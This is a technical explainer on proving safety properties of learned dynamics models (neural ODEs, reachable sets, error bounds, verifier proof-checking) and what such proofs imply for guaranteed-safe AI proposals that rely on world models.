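# What verifying small learned dynamics models teaches about proving AI safety against a world model

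## Learned dynamics, reachability proofs and the world-model proposals

A learned dynamics model is a function, fitted to measurements, that predicts how the state of a system will change. Control theorists and verification researchers have tried to prove facts about such models, for example that a car which moves as the model predicts will never come too close to the car in front. Their models are small, mostly with only a few variables. Guaranteed safe AI, a group of proposals for safe artificial intelligence, relies on the same kind of proof at a vastly larger scale. Someone writes down or learns a mathematical model of the world, then proves that an AI system is safe if the world behaves as the model says. Both kinds of proof are about a model, so what they imply for the real car or the real world depends on how closely the model matches reality.

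### States, differential equations and neural ODEs

The state of a system is the list of numbers that one needs in order to predict its future. For a weight that swings on a spring with some friction, two numbers are enough: its distance from the resting point, z₁, and its velocity, z₂. A differential equation gives the rate at which the state changes as a function of the state itself. In convenient units, the equations for the weight could be

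dz₁/dt = z₂

dz₂/dt = −z₁ − 0.2 z₂

Position changes at a rate equal to the velocity. Velocity changes because the spring pulls the weight back and friction slows it down. We can predict the motion by starting from a known state and taking many short steps, which is called integrating the equations. A weight at rest one unit from the centre has the state (1, 0). After a tenth of a second its state is about (1, −0.1), and after another tenth it is about (0.99, −0.198). Plotted with position on one axis and velocity on the other, the states spiral in to the origin. Practical solvers use more accurate steps than these.

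Physics supplied the equations for the weight. For many systems nobody can write the equations down, and there are only recordings. Call the rule that the real system follows the true dynamics, f. A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation), a design that dates from 2018, replaces the unknown rule with a neural network g, so that dz/dt = g(z). Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, give a two-variable example:

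g(z) = W₂ tanh(W₁z + b₁) + b₂

The network multiplies the two state variables by a table of weights W₁, adds the constants b₁, passes the five results through the S-shaped function tanh, and combines them into two rates of change. It has 27 adjustable numbers. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also assume that g is Lipschitz continuous, which means there is a limit to how steeply its output can change with its input. This assumption guarantees that the equation has a solution.

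Fitting the model means choosing those 27 numbers. The usual recipe starts the model from a recorded starting state, integrates it forward, and compares its prediction x̂(t) with the recorded state x(t) at each recorded time. The quantity to minimise is

loss = average over trajectories and times of w(t) · ‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖²

and an optimiser changes the weights little by little to reduce it. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, train robot models with a loss of this form and let w(t) grow with time, so that the model has to stay accurate over many steps. A low loss means that the model followed the recorded trajectories at the recorded times. It sets no limit on the difference between g and f anywhere else.

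### Reachable sets

A simulated trajectory shows what happens from one starting state. In practice nobody knows the starting state exactly, so a safety claim has to hold for every state it could be. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, from any allowed starting state. Reachability analysis has a long history in software. Engineers use it, for instance, to show that a program with several parallel processes can never lock up, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*.

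The exact reachable set of a differential equation usually cannot be computed, so tools compute a sound over-approximation, which is a larger set guaranteed to contain it. Every trajectory from an allowed start ends inside this larger set, which may also include states that no trajectory visits.

The weight on the spring shows how the calculation works and why its bounds are loose. Suppose the weight's position lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its velocity between −0.1 and 0.1. These ranges form a square, which one step of a tenth of a second turns into a slightly tilted parallelogram. The smallest upright box around the parallelogram runs from 0.89 to 1.11 in position and from −0.208 to 0.008 in velocity, and its area is a fifth larger than the parallelogram's. If the next step starts from that box, it carries the excess forward. Friction shrinks the set that the stepped equations produce, but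 after ten steps the box has about six times that set's area. Verification researchers call this wrapping error. To limit it, most tools use shapes that can tilt with the flow, such as zonotopes, which are symmetrical and have many flat sides.

A sound tool must also account for the neural network and for the error of the time step. Shen and Chou handle the time step with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. Their program guesses an interval, runs the differential equation once with that guess, and checks whether the resulting error fits inside the interval. If it does, the guess was wide enough; otherwise, the program widens the interval and tries again.

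CROWN bounds the network's output over the whole set with two linear functions, one below it and one above. If those bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, a verifier can split the set into pieces and bound the output on each piece separately. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the best-known tool of this kind, reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

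The safety check, which comes last, compares the computed set with a specified unsafe region, such as all states in which two cars are too close. If the set does not overlap that region at any step, the modelled system is safe up to the horizon, the latest time the calculation covers. If they do overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that no trajectory reaches.

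### What the tools can handle

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues published a tool called NNVODE in 2022. By their account, it was the first to compute such sets with certainty for a broad class of neural ODEs, where earlier work had given statistical bounds. They ran it on a desktop computer with a limit of two hours per calculation. The table gives the results of the tool's fastest method for each model in two families of benchmark, a spiral and a damped oscillator much like the weight on the spring.

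| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral, linear model | 2 | 10 s | 7.3–8.0 s |
| Spiral, nonlinear model | 2 | 10 s | 46.2–47.4 s |
| Damped oscillator | 2 | 1 s | 34.0 s |
| Damped oscillator, one variable added | 3 | 1 s | 146.4 s |
| Damped oscillator, two variables added | 4 | 1 s | 441.0 s |

Each added variable multiplied the run time by three or four, and at four variables the tool's three other methods timed out. Longer horizons also increased the run time. On a learned model of a cart that balances a pole, with a starting uncertainty of only 0.0001, NNVODE took 68 seconds to analyze a horizon of 0.1 seconds and 835 seconds to analyze one of two seconds. Some of that time was due to the software rather than the problem, since a rival tool, JuliaReach, analyzed the same two-second horizon in 35.5 seconds. On randomly generated networks whose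 neural ODEs had two to five state variables, run times ranged from 3 seconds to about 20 minutes.

The experiment closest to a real safety proof involved adaptive cruise control, in which a neural network controls a car that follows another. The six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues wrote the relations between these by hand and trained a neural ODE on simulation data to supply the rest of the dynamics. They found that the gap between the cars could never fall below the safe distance under the original equations, a linear learned model or a nonlinear one. The check took 14.9 seconds with the original equations, 0.86 seconds with the linear model and nearly 17 minutes with the nonlinear one.

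Since then the calculations have become much faster. Shen and Chou computed reachable sets over 100 steps for a swarm of six linked quadrotors, with 72 state variables, in about a fifth of a second. In the position variables, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as those they found by simulating 100,000 sampled starts. This was a test of speed and tightness, and they do not present the swarm as a model learned from data. They did learn models for other tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block with a robot arm, and used the reachable sets to plan the arm's movements on real hardware.

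Verification over long horizons remains hard. For a quadrotor under a neural controller, the typical computed set had 1.9 times the volume of the sampled set at the original horizon. At a horizon five times as long, the ratio was 18.6. That ratio excludes runs in which the computed set grew without limit, which made up 42 per cent of runs before refinement.

A set that stays finite may still be too large to prove anything. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six tools on the twelve benchmark problems of a 2025 competition. The problems had 2 to 12 variables and 10 to 50 time steps, and all had known equations and neural controllers. Their own tool, CLIPPER, handled ten, and the next best tool handled eight. No tool handled the quadrotor, with 12 variables over 50 steps, or a spacecraft docking problem with only four variables over 40 steps, so the number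 of variables alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Neural ODE support is now one of many features in the Vanderbilt group's verification software. The September 2026 version, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe in *NNV3*, keeps that support from the previous version and adds new methods for video, graphs and fairness.

All this progress has been in the proofs. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees hold with respect to the learned dynamics, and suggest that users could widen the reachable sets by a separate estimate of the model's error. A model-relative guarantee like this establishes that a system is safe if the world behaves as the model predicts.

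### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems should have to produce guarantees of the same form. The paper argues that testers can find dangerous behaviour, but that their failure to find any proves little. OpenAI, for example, evaluated ChatGPT over several months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper's seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and several specialists in formal verification, among them Clark Barrett, who also co-wrote *Closing the Loop*.

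A guaranteed safe AI system, by their definition, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

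In the formal version, the AI system is a policy π, a rule that picks actions based on past observations. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because some uncertainties have no trustworthy probability. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society set by collective deliberation. They also accept guarantees weaker than a full proof, such as an estimate that converges on the right answer as computing time grows.

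Under this definition, the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and should over-approximate them where feasible. How much detail this takes depends on the specification. For the cruise control, the relevant effects are the motions of two cars. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm may depend on "diverse facts about the real world", and that the specification would need a very detailed model. They ask only for enough detail to decide whether the specification holds, not for a complete model of everything.

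They name seven research agendas as central examples of the family:

- Christian Szegedy's plan to have AI translate the mathematical literature into formal statements and prove them;
- Jeannette Wing's trustworthy AI;
- the verified AI of Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, a set of principles for extending formal methods to learned components;
- Russell's provably beneficial AI;
- the provably safe systems of Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, with proofs that go down to the physical hardware;
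- David Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI, now a British government programme;
- Bengio's "cautious scientist" AI, which would infer many candidate theories of the world from data and weigh them by their probability.

These agendas differ in where the world model comes from, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options from no model to models derived from physics and beyond. Engineers can write a model by hand where they know or control the environment, as they do for aircraft controllers. For systems that deal directly with people, economies or ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that hand-written models may not be accurate enough, and that machines will have to learn or generate the model. Even a model built on the laws of physics would need data. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

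### The small case and the large one

The cruise-control experiment has the same three parts, with the neural ODE as the world model, the safe distance as the specification and NNVODE as the verifier. In this small case, engineers can also measure the gap between model and reality by driving the car again and comparing the results, whereas nobody can rerun an economy to see how it would have responded to a different output from an AI system. The experiment's data came from a simulator with known equations, so Manzanas Lopez and colleagues could run the same reachability analysis on the original system, and they found largely similar reachable sets.

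A model-relative guarantee supports a claim about the real system, called a transferred guarantee, only if we add premises about how far the model can be wrong. This is a point of logic, so it holds however many variables the model has. The questions are what those premises are, how hard they are to establish, and how far we can rely on a guarantee about an AI system when they are difficult or impossible to check. Researchers who work with small models have had to state their premises exactly and have often been able to test them. If a premise is hard to establish for a weight on a spring, which is easy to measure and has dynamics that don't change, that is some reason to expect trouble with a model of human society.

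Difficulties in verifying small learned dynamics models give only some reason to expect the same difficulties with a world model for an AI system. Unlike a neural ODE, the world model need not be designed to predict every detail. It could be deliberately vague, or list possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, so that the proof has to cover them all. It could also describe a narrow setting that engineers built to be predictable. Any of these could remove a difficulty that looks unavoidable in the small case, so each premise of the comparison has to be tested separately.

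## What a proof about a learned model establishes about the real system

Every step in the proof of a model-relative guarantee can be correct, and the real system can still fail in the way the proof rules out. An example with a single state variable shows how this happens and what an engineer must add to get a transferred guarantee.

### Two rules that nearly agree

Suppose the learned model is g(x) = −x. Under this model, the state moves toward zero at a rate equal to its distance from zero. Suppose the true dynamics, which are unknown, are f(x) = −x + 0.2x³. The two differ by 0.2|x|³, which is at most 0.025 for states between −0.5 and 0.5. An engineer who recorded the system only in that range would find that the model fits well.

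The model is easily proved to return to zero from any start, because the solution of dx/dt = −x is the starting value multiplied by e^(−t). From a start of 2.3, the model's state falls to 0.54 after 1.45 units of time. The real system's state grows from the same start, because its initial rate of change is −2.3 + 2.43, or about +0.13. The cubic term makes this growth accelerate, and the state goes to infinity before 1.46 units of time have passed. The real system returns to zero from starts between zero and √5 (about 2.24) but diverges from any start above √5. The proof is correct for the model dx/dt = −x, but it does not establish that the real system returns to zero from any start.

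A weaker proof does transfer to the real system, because it covers every system whose rate of change stays within 0.025 of −x while the state x is between −0.5 and 0.5. At 0.5, the rate of any such system is between −0.525 and −0.475, so the state moves inward, and it moves inward at −0.5 for the same reason. A system that starts in this interval therefore cannot leave it, and a little more algebra shows that its state is within 0.05 of zero after three units of time. The real system is one of these systems, so both facts hold for it too. This is less than we could prove about the model, whose state gets as close to zero as we like.

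The same reasoning over a wider interval gives a weaker result. Between −2 and 2, the mismatch reaches 1.6. The state still cannot leave, because its rate at the edge is at most −2 + 1.6 = −0.4, but we can only show that it gets within about 1.6 of zero. Between −2.3 and 2.3, the mismatch reaches 2.43, which exceeds the model's inward rate of 2.3 at the edge, so the proof correctly fails.

### The premises of the transfer argument

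Written out in general, the argument has five premises:

- The proof covers every system that differs from g by at most ε in a stated region, and not only g itself.
- The true dynamics f differ from g by at most ε everywhere in that region.
- The real system starts in the set of starting states that the proof assumes.
- The real system stays in the region up to the horizon.
- The verifier is sound, meaning that whenever it reports a proof, the result is true of the systems it analyzed.

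If all five hold, the real system is safe up to the horizon. Whether the proof covers every nearby system and whether the verifier is sound are questions of mathematics and software, which someone with the model, the number ε and enough computing time can settle without access to the real system. Only measurements of the real system can provide evidence about whether f is within ε of g and whether the system starts where the proof assumes.

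In the example, the mismatch bound was enough to prove that the system stays in the region, because every system within the bound moves inward at the edge. Without such a proof, staying in the region is a further claim about the world. That claim is delicate because the mismatch bound holds only inside the region, so once the system leaves, the argument puts no limit on what it does next.

Recent work on control has the same structure. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) makes assumptions that place the unknown system in a set of models, then proves safety for the whole set. *SAD-Flower* (2025), which studies a planner with a learned model, assumes a bound on the model's error at every point and acknowledges that consistency with the true dynamics "cannot be formally guaranteed without access to the true system".

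If the true dynamics are a known formula, the bound on the mismatch can also be proved mathematically. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to represent the reachable set of a simple vehicle with a position, a velocity and a commanded acceleration. It then uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas and can sometimes prove that there are none. The solver looks for any state and time at which the network violates the equation that defines the reachable set by more than a fixed amount. Whenever it finds one, the method trains the network further near that point and runs the search again. Once the solver proves that no such point is left, the error bound holds over the whole region, including points that were never sampled. The search needs a formula for the true dynamics, which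 engineers don't have for a system they know only through recordings.

### Planning with a learned model

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) worked through the argument in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, giving numbers for nearly every premise. They used a neural network fitted to data as the model and looked for a sequence of controls that takes a robot from a start to a goal without hitting anything. At each time step, the real system moves from state x, with control u, to f(x, u), and the model predicts g(x, u).

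They bound the mismatch as follows. At a training point the model's error is known, because there is a measurement to compare it with. Away from that point the error can change by at most L times the distance, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the error f − g. Taking the worst case over a whole region gives

ε = L·b + e

where b is the largest distance from any point in the region to the nearest training point, and e is the largest error at a training point.

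For the one-variable example, suppose we have measurements at −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Every point in that range is within b = 0.125 of a measurement, the largest error at the measurements is e = 0.025, and the steepest slope of the error in the range is L = 0.15. These give ε ≈ 0.044, which is safely above the true maximum error of 0.025. At x = 2.3, which is 1.8 from the nearest measurement, the same L gives a bound of 0.295, but the true error is 2.43. The bound fails there because a Lipschitz constant is valid only in the region where it has been established.

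Knuth and colleagues therefore restrict the claim to a trusted domain. They discard training points where the model's error is unusually large, and define the domain as everything within a distance r of at least one remaining point. The planner keeps every planned state and control at least ε from the domain's edge, so that a miss of ε still lands inside. This requires r to be larger than ε. Because every point in the domain is within r of a training point, ε is at most L·r + e, so a suitable r exists whenever L is less than 1. If the estimate of L is 1 or more, their program reports failure.

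The method corrects the control at every step so that small errors don't add up over a long plan. Suppose the plan puts the robot at x₅, but its actual state is up to ε away. The controller looks for a new control with which the model, starting from the actual state, predicts the next planned state x₆ exactly. The real system differs from the model by at most ε, so it lands within ε of x₆. The same correction is repeated from there, so the error never exceeds ε, however long the plan is.

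The correction exists only for certain systems. Knuth and colleagues use models of the form g(x, u) = g₀(x) + g₁(x)u, so finding the new control means solving a set of linear equations, with one equation for each state variable and one unknown for each control. If there are fewer controls than state variables, these equations usually have no solution. The method therefore needs at least as many controls as state variables. A robot arm can meet this requirement if each joint takes a velocity command. A car with two controls, for turning and acceleration, has too few because its state variables are position, heading and speed.

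The planner also has to check in advance that the corrected control will exist and be within the robot's limits. This check requires Lipschitz constants for g₀ and g₁ as well as for f − g. Knuth and colleagues estimate all three statistically from the steepest slopes in a sample, but a sample can miss the steepest place, so the estimates may be too low. They set the procedure so that each estimate should be high enough with probability 0.975, which gives a probability of 0.975³, or about 0.93, that all three are. If they are, the guarantee holds for every plan and for all time. The remaining 7 per cent is the probability that there is no guarantee, which is different from the share of runs that fail.

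Only one of the three constants describes the real world. The other two describe a neural network whose weights are known, so it is possible in principle to prove bounds on them. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, makes this point about its own constants and explains that it uses sampling because the exact methods do not yet scale.

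### What the experiments found

Knuth and colleagues tested the method on an invented two-variable system, a quadrotor and a seven-joint robot arm. For comparison, they also ran an ordinary planner that ignored the mismatch bound, the trusted domain and the check that a correction exists. The table gives the largest tracking error, which is the distance between the planned and actual states, over all test runs with corrections at every step.

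| System | State variables | Training samples | Extra samples to estimate L | ε | Test runs | Worst tracking error | Worst error, ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented system | 2 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.215 | 70 | 0.199 | 15.21 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 9 million | 1 million | 0.134 | 100 | 0.008 or 0.011 | 153.26 |
| Robot arm | 7 | 2,475 | 275 | 0.111 | 25 | 0.038 | 1.265 |
| Robot arm with obstacles | 7 | 15,266 | 1,696 | 0.111 | 20 | 0.107 | not given |

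Knuth and colleagues give two figures for the quadrotor's worst error, both far below ε. The arm needed so few samples because its samples lie close to a few demonstrated movements.

The bound held in every run. The quadrotor had no collisions in 500 further plans among obstacles, while the ordinary planner's path led to a collision. The arm did not collide either, but its collision check tested random positions within ε of the plan and could have missed a collision, so it was not strictly a proof.

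Because the correction makes the model's prediction equal to the planned state, each tracking error also directly measures the mismatch at a place the robot visited. For the quadrotor, the mismatch was less than a tenth of ε. For the arm with obstacles, it was 0.107 against a bound of 0.111, so a bound 4 per cent lower would have been false. The margin varies widely, and nobody could have known it in advance.

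Corrections based on a bad model can increase the error. When the quadrotor followed the ordinary planner's paths, its largest error in a run averaged 4.3 without corrections and 10.6 with them, since the paths led into regions where the model was badly wrong. Keeping plans within the trusted domain was not enough by itself either. On the two-variable system, the largest error for these plans averaged 12.8 without corrections.

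In all of these experiments the "true" system was a simulation. The two-variable system and the quadrotor were equations that Knuth and colleagues had written down, and the arm was a model in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They could therefore sample f at any state and control, with no measurement noise. Real recordings are noisy, and noise breaks the estimate of L, because if two recordings of the same state and control have different outcomes, the slope between them is infinite. The simulated quadrotor was also an easy case. Its state consisted only of position and orientation, and six controls set the six rates of change directly, whereas a real quadrotor has four rotors. The results are good evidence that the mathematics is right and that the estimates can work under ideal sampling, but not that any physical robot satisfies the premises.

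### Removing one premise at a time

The 2021 follow-up no longer requires as many controls as states. Its controller makes nearby trajectories of the model converge at a known rate, which limits how far the mismatch can push the system off its plan. Chou and colleagues tested it on a car with four state variables, a quadrotor with six and a rope with 22, again all in simulation. They also tested four variants, each with a cruder mismatch bound, no trusted domain or both. The table counts the runs in which the system went outside the error bound computed by the planner.

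| Mismatch bound | Plan must stay in trusted domain | Car, 50 runs | Quadrotor, 65 runs | Rope, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with distance from the data, using L | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error | yes | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error | yes | 0 (no plan found in 19) | no plan found | 6 |
| Largest training error | no | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Grows with distance from the data, using L | no | 43 | 65 | 9 |

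The planners that could leave the trusted domain did worst. The better formula did not prevent this, because it used a value of L that was valid only inside that domain. Using the largest training error as the bound failed on both systems, although it looks like a cautious choice. For the quadrotor, the bound was too large to permit any plan. For the rope, it was too small, because the model's error was larger between the training points than at any of them.

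People do use the largest training error as a bound on the error everywhere in a region. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, replaced a slow controller with a fast neural network. They proved that the reachable set of the original system lies inside the set computed for the network version, once that set is enlarged by a margin that depends on the largest difference between the two controllers. The theorem requires a bound on that difference at every point of a region that contains both systems' trajectories. In their first experiment they used 0.19, the largest error over about 99,000 training points on a grid. The simulated trajectories did stay inside the enlarged sets, but the theorem does not apply until someone shows that the error is no larger between the grid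 points. Someone could show this here, because the original controller is defined by a known optimisation problem.

### A real robot with oil on one wheel

There are fewer tests on hardware. In *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023), Wang, Chen and colleagues had a small wheeled robot visit two places in a given order while avoiding three obstacles. They computed reachable sets from a simulator with three state variables and a random disturbance of at most 0.002 per step in each. Their method samples 600,000 starting states, and each resulting set has a probability of at least 0.9996 of covering everything the simulator can do. Over 43 steps, this guarantees a probability of at least 0.9829 that the robot completes the task.

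The real robot completed it in all 11 runs, but some of its trajectories went slightly outside the computed sets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the model and in the robot's estimate of its own position. So the premise about the mismatch was probably already false in these runs, and the clearance around the obstacles was large enough to prevent a collision. When they then put oil on one wheel, the robot left the computed sets and hit an obstacle, even though it started inside the assumed set and used the same controllers. The 0.9829 figure was the same with and without the oil, because it measures how well the samples covered the simulator.

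One response is to widen the model until it covers the real system's observed behavior. *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) calls a model reachset conformant if, in every test, all measured outputs lie inside the model's reachable set for that test. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) applies the idea to robots that touch things, adding nondeterminism until the model encloses the measurements. This replaces a vague claim that the model is good with an exact, checkable one. But the exact claim covers only the tests, so conformance in tests on a dry floor does not establish that the model covers behavior on an oily one.

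Another response is to check the premise while the system runs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that generates a provably correct monitor from a verified model. The monitor checks whether the model allows each observed step, and a fallback controller takes over if it doesn't. We then need to know only that f has been close to g along the path so far, rather than everywhere. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), recovery is straightforward when the monitor catches a bad control decision before it reaches the motors, since the system can discard it. But the monitor can detect a departure from the model in the physical motion only after it has happened. A monitor on the oily robot could have reacted only after the wheel slipped, which might have been too late if the obstacle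 was close.

### Checking the verifier

The premise that the verifier is sound can also be false. Reachability tools are large programs with intricate numerical code, and a rounding error or a missing term can make the computed set slightly too small. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, November 2026) presents a way to check the output of these tools without trusting them.

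Qian and Platzer borrowed the idea from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. The fastest solvers are too complicated to verify, so they now have to write out a proof with each answer, and a much simpler verified program checks it. Qian and Platzer do the same for tools that, like Shen and Chou's, use Taylor models. The tool records its polynomial and interval for each time step, and the checker repeats the test of whether the error fits inside the interval. In one of their examples, for the equation dx/dt = x², the tool's interval is ±0.125 and the recomputed error lies between −0.047 and 0.082, so the step passes. The checker also confirms that the end of each step lies inside the start of the next, and that the whole chain satisfies the user's safety condition.

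Qian and Platzer extracted 17 of these records from three established tools, on benchmark problems with two to seven variables. All eight from Ariadne passed. All nine from Flow* and JuliaReach failed, eight of them at the first step. A failed check means that the record does not justify the computed set, which may still be correct. But the failures led Qian and Platzer to bugs, and they built two small examples in which the answers were wrong. In one, Flow* reported that a system was safe although an exact solution broke the safety condition. The solution exceeded the computed upper limit by about 0.00000013. In the other, the solver that JuliaReach relies on gave an upper limit that was too low by about 0.0000018.

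Errors of this size would rarely affect a robot, and Qian and Platzer say that they do not mean to criticise the tools. But the errors do affect whether a result can be called a proof, because a user of either tool could not have known that there was an error, or how large it was.

Of the five premises, this is the easiest to repair, because the equation, the starting set, the polynomials and the intervals are all in the computer. If a check fails, a programmer can find the faulty step, correct the code and run it again without taking new measurements. The fast version of the checker is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is true. Qian and Platzer used an AI model, GPT Astra, to help write their checkers. This weakens the assurance little, because Lean verifies the proof whoever wrote the code. Users still have to trust Lean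 and its compiler, but those are the same for every problem. The same checker also works for every later calculation of the same kind. Nobody can build a similar checker for the claim that f is within ε of g, because f is not in the computer.

The checks that passed took between 16 seconds and 31 minutes on an ordinary desktop processor, and the longest covered nearly 135,000 time steps. The method so far handles only polynomial equations, which excludes a neural ODE that uses tanh. It also does not cover tools that use zonotopes instead of Taylor models, though Qian and Platzer name the zonotope tools as a next step. Extending the checker to neural networks would require verified bounds on functions such as tanh, which is again a problem in mathematics and programming.

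## How the error bound grows with the prediction horizon

A model's predictions can drift away from the real system even when the mismatch bound is true and the verifier is sound. The bound ε limits the difference between the model's rate of change and the real system's. But a safety claim is about states, and a small difference in rate can add up to a large difference in state over time. How fast that difference grows determines how far ahead a guarantee proved for the model can hold for the real system.

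### Grönwall's bound

Start the real system and the model from the same state. Let x(t) be the real state, y(t) the predicted state and d(t) the distance between them. The real state changes at the rate f(x) and the predicted state at the rate g(y). Adding and subtracting g(x) splits the difference between these rates into two parts:

f(x) − g(y) = [f(x) − g(x)] + [g(x) − g(y)]

The first bracket compares the two rules at the same state, so its size is at most ε. The second compares the model's output at two states that are d apart, so its size is at most L·d, where L is the Lipschitz constant of g. The distance therefore grows at a rate of at most ε + L·d. At first d is zero and only ε contributes. As d increases, the second term takes over, and the error grows in proportion to itself. Solving for the fastest growth that this rate allows gives Grönwall's bound:

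d(t) ≤ (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1)

*Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) and *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026), two papers on keeping learned models stable over long predictions, derive the bound this way. If the starting state is also uncertain by up to δ, the bound gains a term δe^(Lt).

The table gives the bound for L = 2 and two sizes of mismatch.

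| Time | Bound for ε = 0.01 | Bound for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.0032 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 110 | 11 |

A model that is ten times as accurate has an error bound ten times smaller at every time, but this extends the horizon very little. Suppose the safety proof allows an error of up to 1. The bound reaches 1 after 2.65 units of time if ε is 0.01, after 3.80 if ε is 0.001, and after 4.95 if ε is 0.0001. Each tenfold reduction in ε adds about 1.15 units, which is ln(10)/L. For a horizon of 10, ε would have to be about four billionths.

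*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) concludes that a factor of e^(2×5), or about 22,000, would make such a bound "practically useless". It suggests computing the constants separately for each short stretch of time, using only the states the solution can be in during that stretch. This helps when the model is steep in some places and flat in others.

We can also split the error into two terms by adding and subtracting f(y). The bound then contains the Lipschitz constant of f, and ε has to hold only along the predicted path, which the engineer knows. The version above uses the Lipschitz constant of g, whose formula we know, but ε has to hold along the real path, which nobody knows in advance. Both versions require a fact about the real system that can't be derived from the model.

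### When the growth is real

Grönwall's bound depends on the model only through L, so it can be the same for a model that pushes trajectories apart and one that pulls them together. For example, dx/dt = 2x and dx/dt = −2x both have L = 2. Suppose the real system's rate of change is exactly 0.01 higher than the model's in each case. For 2x, the error equals the bound, reaching 110 after five units of time, so a tighter bound would require more information about the model. For −2x, the pull toward zero keeps the error below 0.005 forever.

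The logarithmic norm supplies the missing information. It is the fastest rate at which two of the model's trajectories can separate, as a proportion of the distance between them. It is 2 for the first model and −2 for the second, and it can replace L in the bound. If it is negative, all the model's trajectories approach one another, and the model is called contracting. Earlier errors then shrink as new ones are added, so the bound on the total error levels off at ε divided by the rate of contraction. The model dx/dt = −x is contracting, which is why a useful proof about it could transfer to a real system with a cubic term.

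The error bound can also depend on how we measure distance. If the model is the equations for the weight on a spring and ε is 0.01, three correct calculations give very different bounds.

| Quantity used in the bound | Its value | After 10 seconds | After 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 1.105 | 570 | about 10⁴⁶ |
| Logarithmic norm, ordinary distance | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic norm, weighted distance | −0.1 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

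Friction acts only on velocity, so two trajectories with the same velocity and different positions are not approaching each other at that moment. The logarithmic norm for ordinary distance is therefore zero, and errors add up at the constant rate ε. The weighted distance is the square root of a² + 0.2ab + b², where a is the difference in position and b the difference in velocity. By this measure, any two trajectories approach each other at a rate of 0.1 per second. The last row uses a formula from *Learning Certified Control using Contraction Metric* (2020), which trains controllers that come with a weighting of this kind. For a shared starting state, the formula is

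error ≤ √(M/m) · (ε/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

Here λ = 0.1 is the contraction rate, and M = 1.1 and m = 0.9 are the largest and smallest factors by which the weighting changes a squared distance. The model and ε are the same in all three rows, so the difference between 10⁴⁶ and 0.11 comes entirely from the mathematics used to derive the bound. A uselessly large bound may only mean that nobody has found a good way to measure distance. The tutorial *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) makes the same comparison for learned controllers and shows that the error bound grows exponentially without contraction but stays proportional to the learning error with it.

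In a chaotic system, the error grows however distance is measured, because nearby trajectories separate exponentially on average, even though the state stays within a limited range. A simple example is a system that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by four at each step and drops the whole-number part. An error of one billionth in the starting number grows fourfold at each step and is as large as the whole range after 15 steps. Measuring the starting number ten times more accurately delays this by less than two steps.

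We can prove some safety claims even when a system is chaotic. The number in this example always stays below 1, and we can prove this for every horizon without predicting its value. Chaos is a problem for guarantees that depend on the system's state at a given time.

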